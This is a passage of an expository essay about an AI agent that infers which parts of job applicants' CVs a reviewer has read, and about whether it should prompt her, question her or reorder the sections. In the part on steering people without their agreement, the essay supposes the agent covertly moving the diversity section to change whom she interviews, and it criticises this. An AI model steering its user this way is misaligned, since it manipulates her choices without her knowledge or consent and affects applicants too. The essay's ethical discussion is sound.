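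All these stories and conversations also have rules about who perceives what. In most cases, a character who is present perceives everything that happens, as with the robot. Some of the stories also have a rule that listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did. An agent in Ann's lab would have no such rules. Ann has the whole CV in front of her, and the agent has to find out which parts she took in.

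The errors that remained in the conversations suggest that this would be difficult, because they were mainly about who had heard what. For example, a model might treat someone who caught only the end of a discussion as having heard all of it, or infer that a latecomer knew about an earlier remark because a later one was related to it. The same kind of error about Ann would be to infer that she had read a whole page because she had mentioned one line of it.

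### What an agent can do about an oversight

Dissing and Bolander's robot also acts on what it infers. If someone says they have come to pick up the red cube, the robot checks whether the following is true for any box x:

In(cube, x) ∧ ¬B_i In(cube, x).

If the robot finds that the cube is in box x but person i doesn't believe it is, the robot says where the cube is. Otherwise it stays quiet. If someone reaches for a box without speaking, the robot checks whether they wrongly believe a cube is inside, and if so tells them where it has gone. Dissing and Bolander wanted a robot that wouldn't let people search in vain or keep telling them things they already knew. They demonstrated this behaviour but did not measure how much it helped.

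By the same rule, the agent in Ann's lab should speak up if the CV shows diversity work, Ann doesn't know about it, and she needs to know for her decision. The agent would be less certain than the robot about the last two conditions. If it prompted Ann after every blank diversity field, about a third of its prompts would be unnecessary, based on the figures used earlier. The person at the table also told the robot what they had come for, whereas Ann and her lab may disagree about whether diversity work should affect the ranking.

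If the agent decides to act, its simplest option is to tell her. It should probably report only what it has observed, for instance that the CV has a diversity section on page three and her form doesn't mention it. That is true whether she skipped the section or read and dismissed it, while a message saying she is biased could easily be wrong. But telling people about a pattern may not be enough to change it, as the journalist Adrienne LaFrance found with her own reporting.

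The agent could instead ask Ann what she made of the applicant's outreach projects. If she has read about them, she can explain why they didn't count for much, and if she hasn't, she will need to look. Her answer would help the agent avoid mistaking a preference for an oversight. The agent should ask after she has submitted the form but before the ranking is final, so she can still change her mind. However, a question takes more of her time than a short message, and like a reminder, it may lead her to say what she thinks the lab wants to hear.

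A third option is to reorder the CV's sections. Suppose Ann gets tired as she reads, so her chance of taking in a section depends only on its position. In this invented example, she takes in the first section 95% of the time, the second 85%, the third 60% and the fourth 40%.

| Section | Usual order | Diversity work first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Teaching | 85% | 60% | 70% |
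| Service | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Diversity work | 40% | 95% | 70% |

Moving the diversity section to the front more than doubles the chance that Ann takes it in, but the other three sections together lose the 55 percentage points it gains. If the lab shuffles the sections for each CV, Ann will miss as much as before, but she won't keep missing the same section, so her lapses will no longer add up to a bias against diversity work. Shuffling won't help if she always looks for the publications first, wherever they are.

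### Steering people without their agreement

If the agent moves the diversity section to the front without telling Ann, it may change whom she invites for interview, and she gets no chance to object. If it had argued that diversity work deserves more weight, she could have disagreed. Critics often raise the same concern about nudges, which change how people see their options without removing any.

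The usual order of a CV isn't neutral, because it already favours publications. People often reply that some steering is unavoidable, since a CV has to have some order, but this doesn't justify choosing an order to produce a particular result. The lab could shuffle the sections instead, which favours none of them.

Defenders of nudging also point out that Ann can still give the diversity section no weight. This reply is strong when the agent only tells her what she seems to have missed, because she can read the page and make up her own mind. It is weaker when the agent highlights or moves things, since attention can influence a choice by itself. The small shifts found in research on gaze and choice would rarely matter when one applicant is clearly better, but they could change the outcome when two applicants are nearly equal.

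The lab can answer much of the objection by asking Ann first. Before she reads any CVs, it could explain what the agent records, what it may move and who will see the results, and let her turn the prompts off. It could also check whether each method would still work if she knew about it. Shuffling would, but highlighting that looks like part of the applicant's own formatting might not, because she could discount it once she knew where it came from. Even so, her agreement may not be entirely free, since a junior reviewer could find it hard to refuse software her employer wants her to use.

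The applicants also have a stake in how Ann reads, so her agreement is not all that matters. If Smith and Archer are right that people can be due a certain amount of attention, the lab may owe applicants a full reading whether or not Ann wants to give one. It could then openly require reviewers to read every section, without any hidden steering. This reason for overruling Ann doesn't apply to an app that helps her choose lunch, because that choice mainly affects her.

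The agent's designers also steer reviewers by deciding what it checks. If it looks only for neglected diversity work, it will never remind anyone about teaching. The lab's attention would then shift towards diversity work even if every reminder were accurate. Reviewers couldn't discover this from the reminders alone, so the lab would need to show them the full list of checks and let them challenge it.
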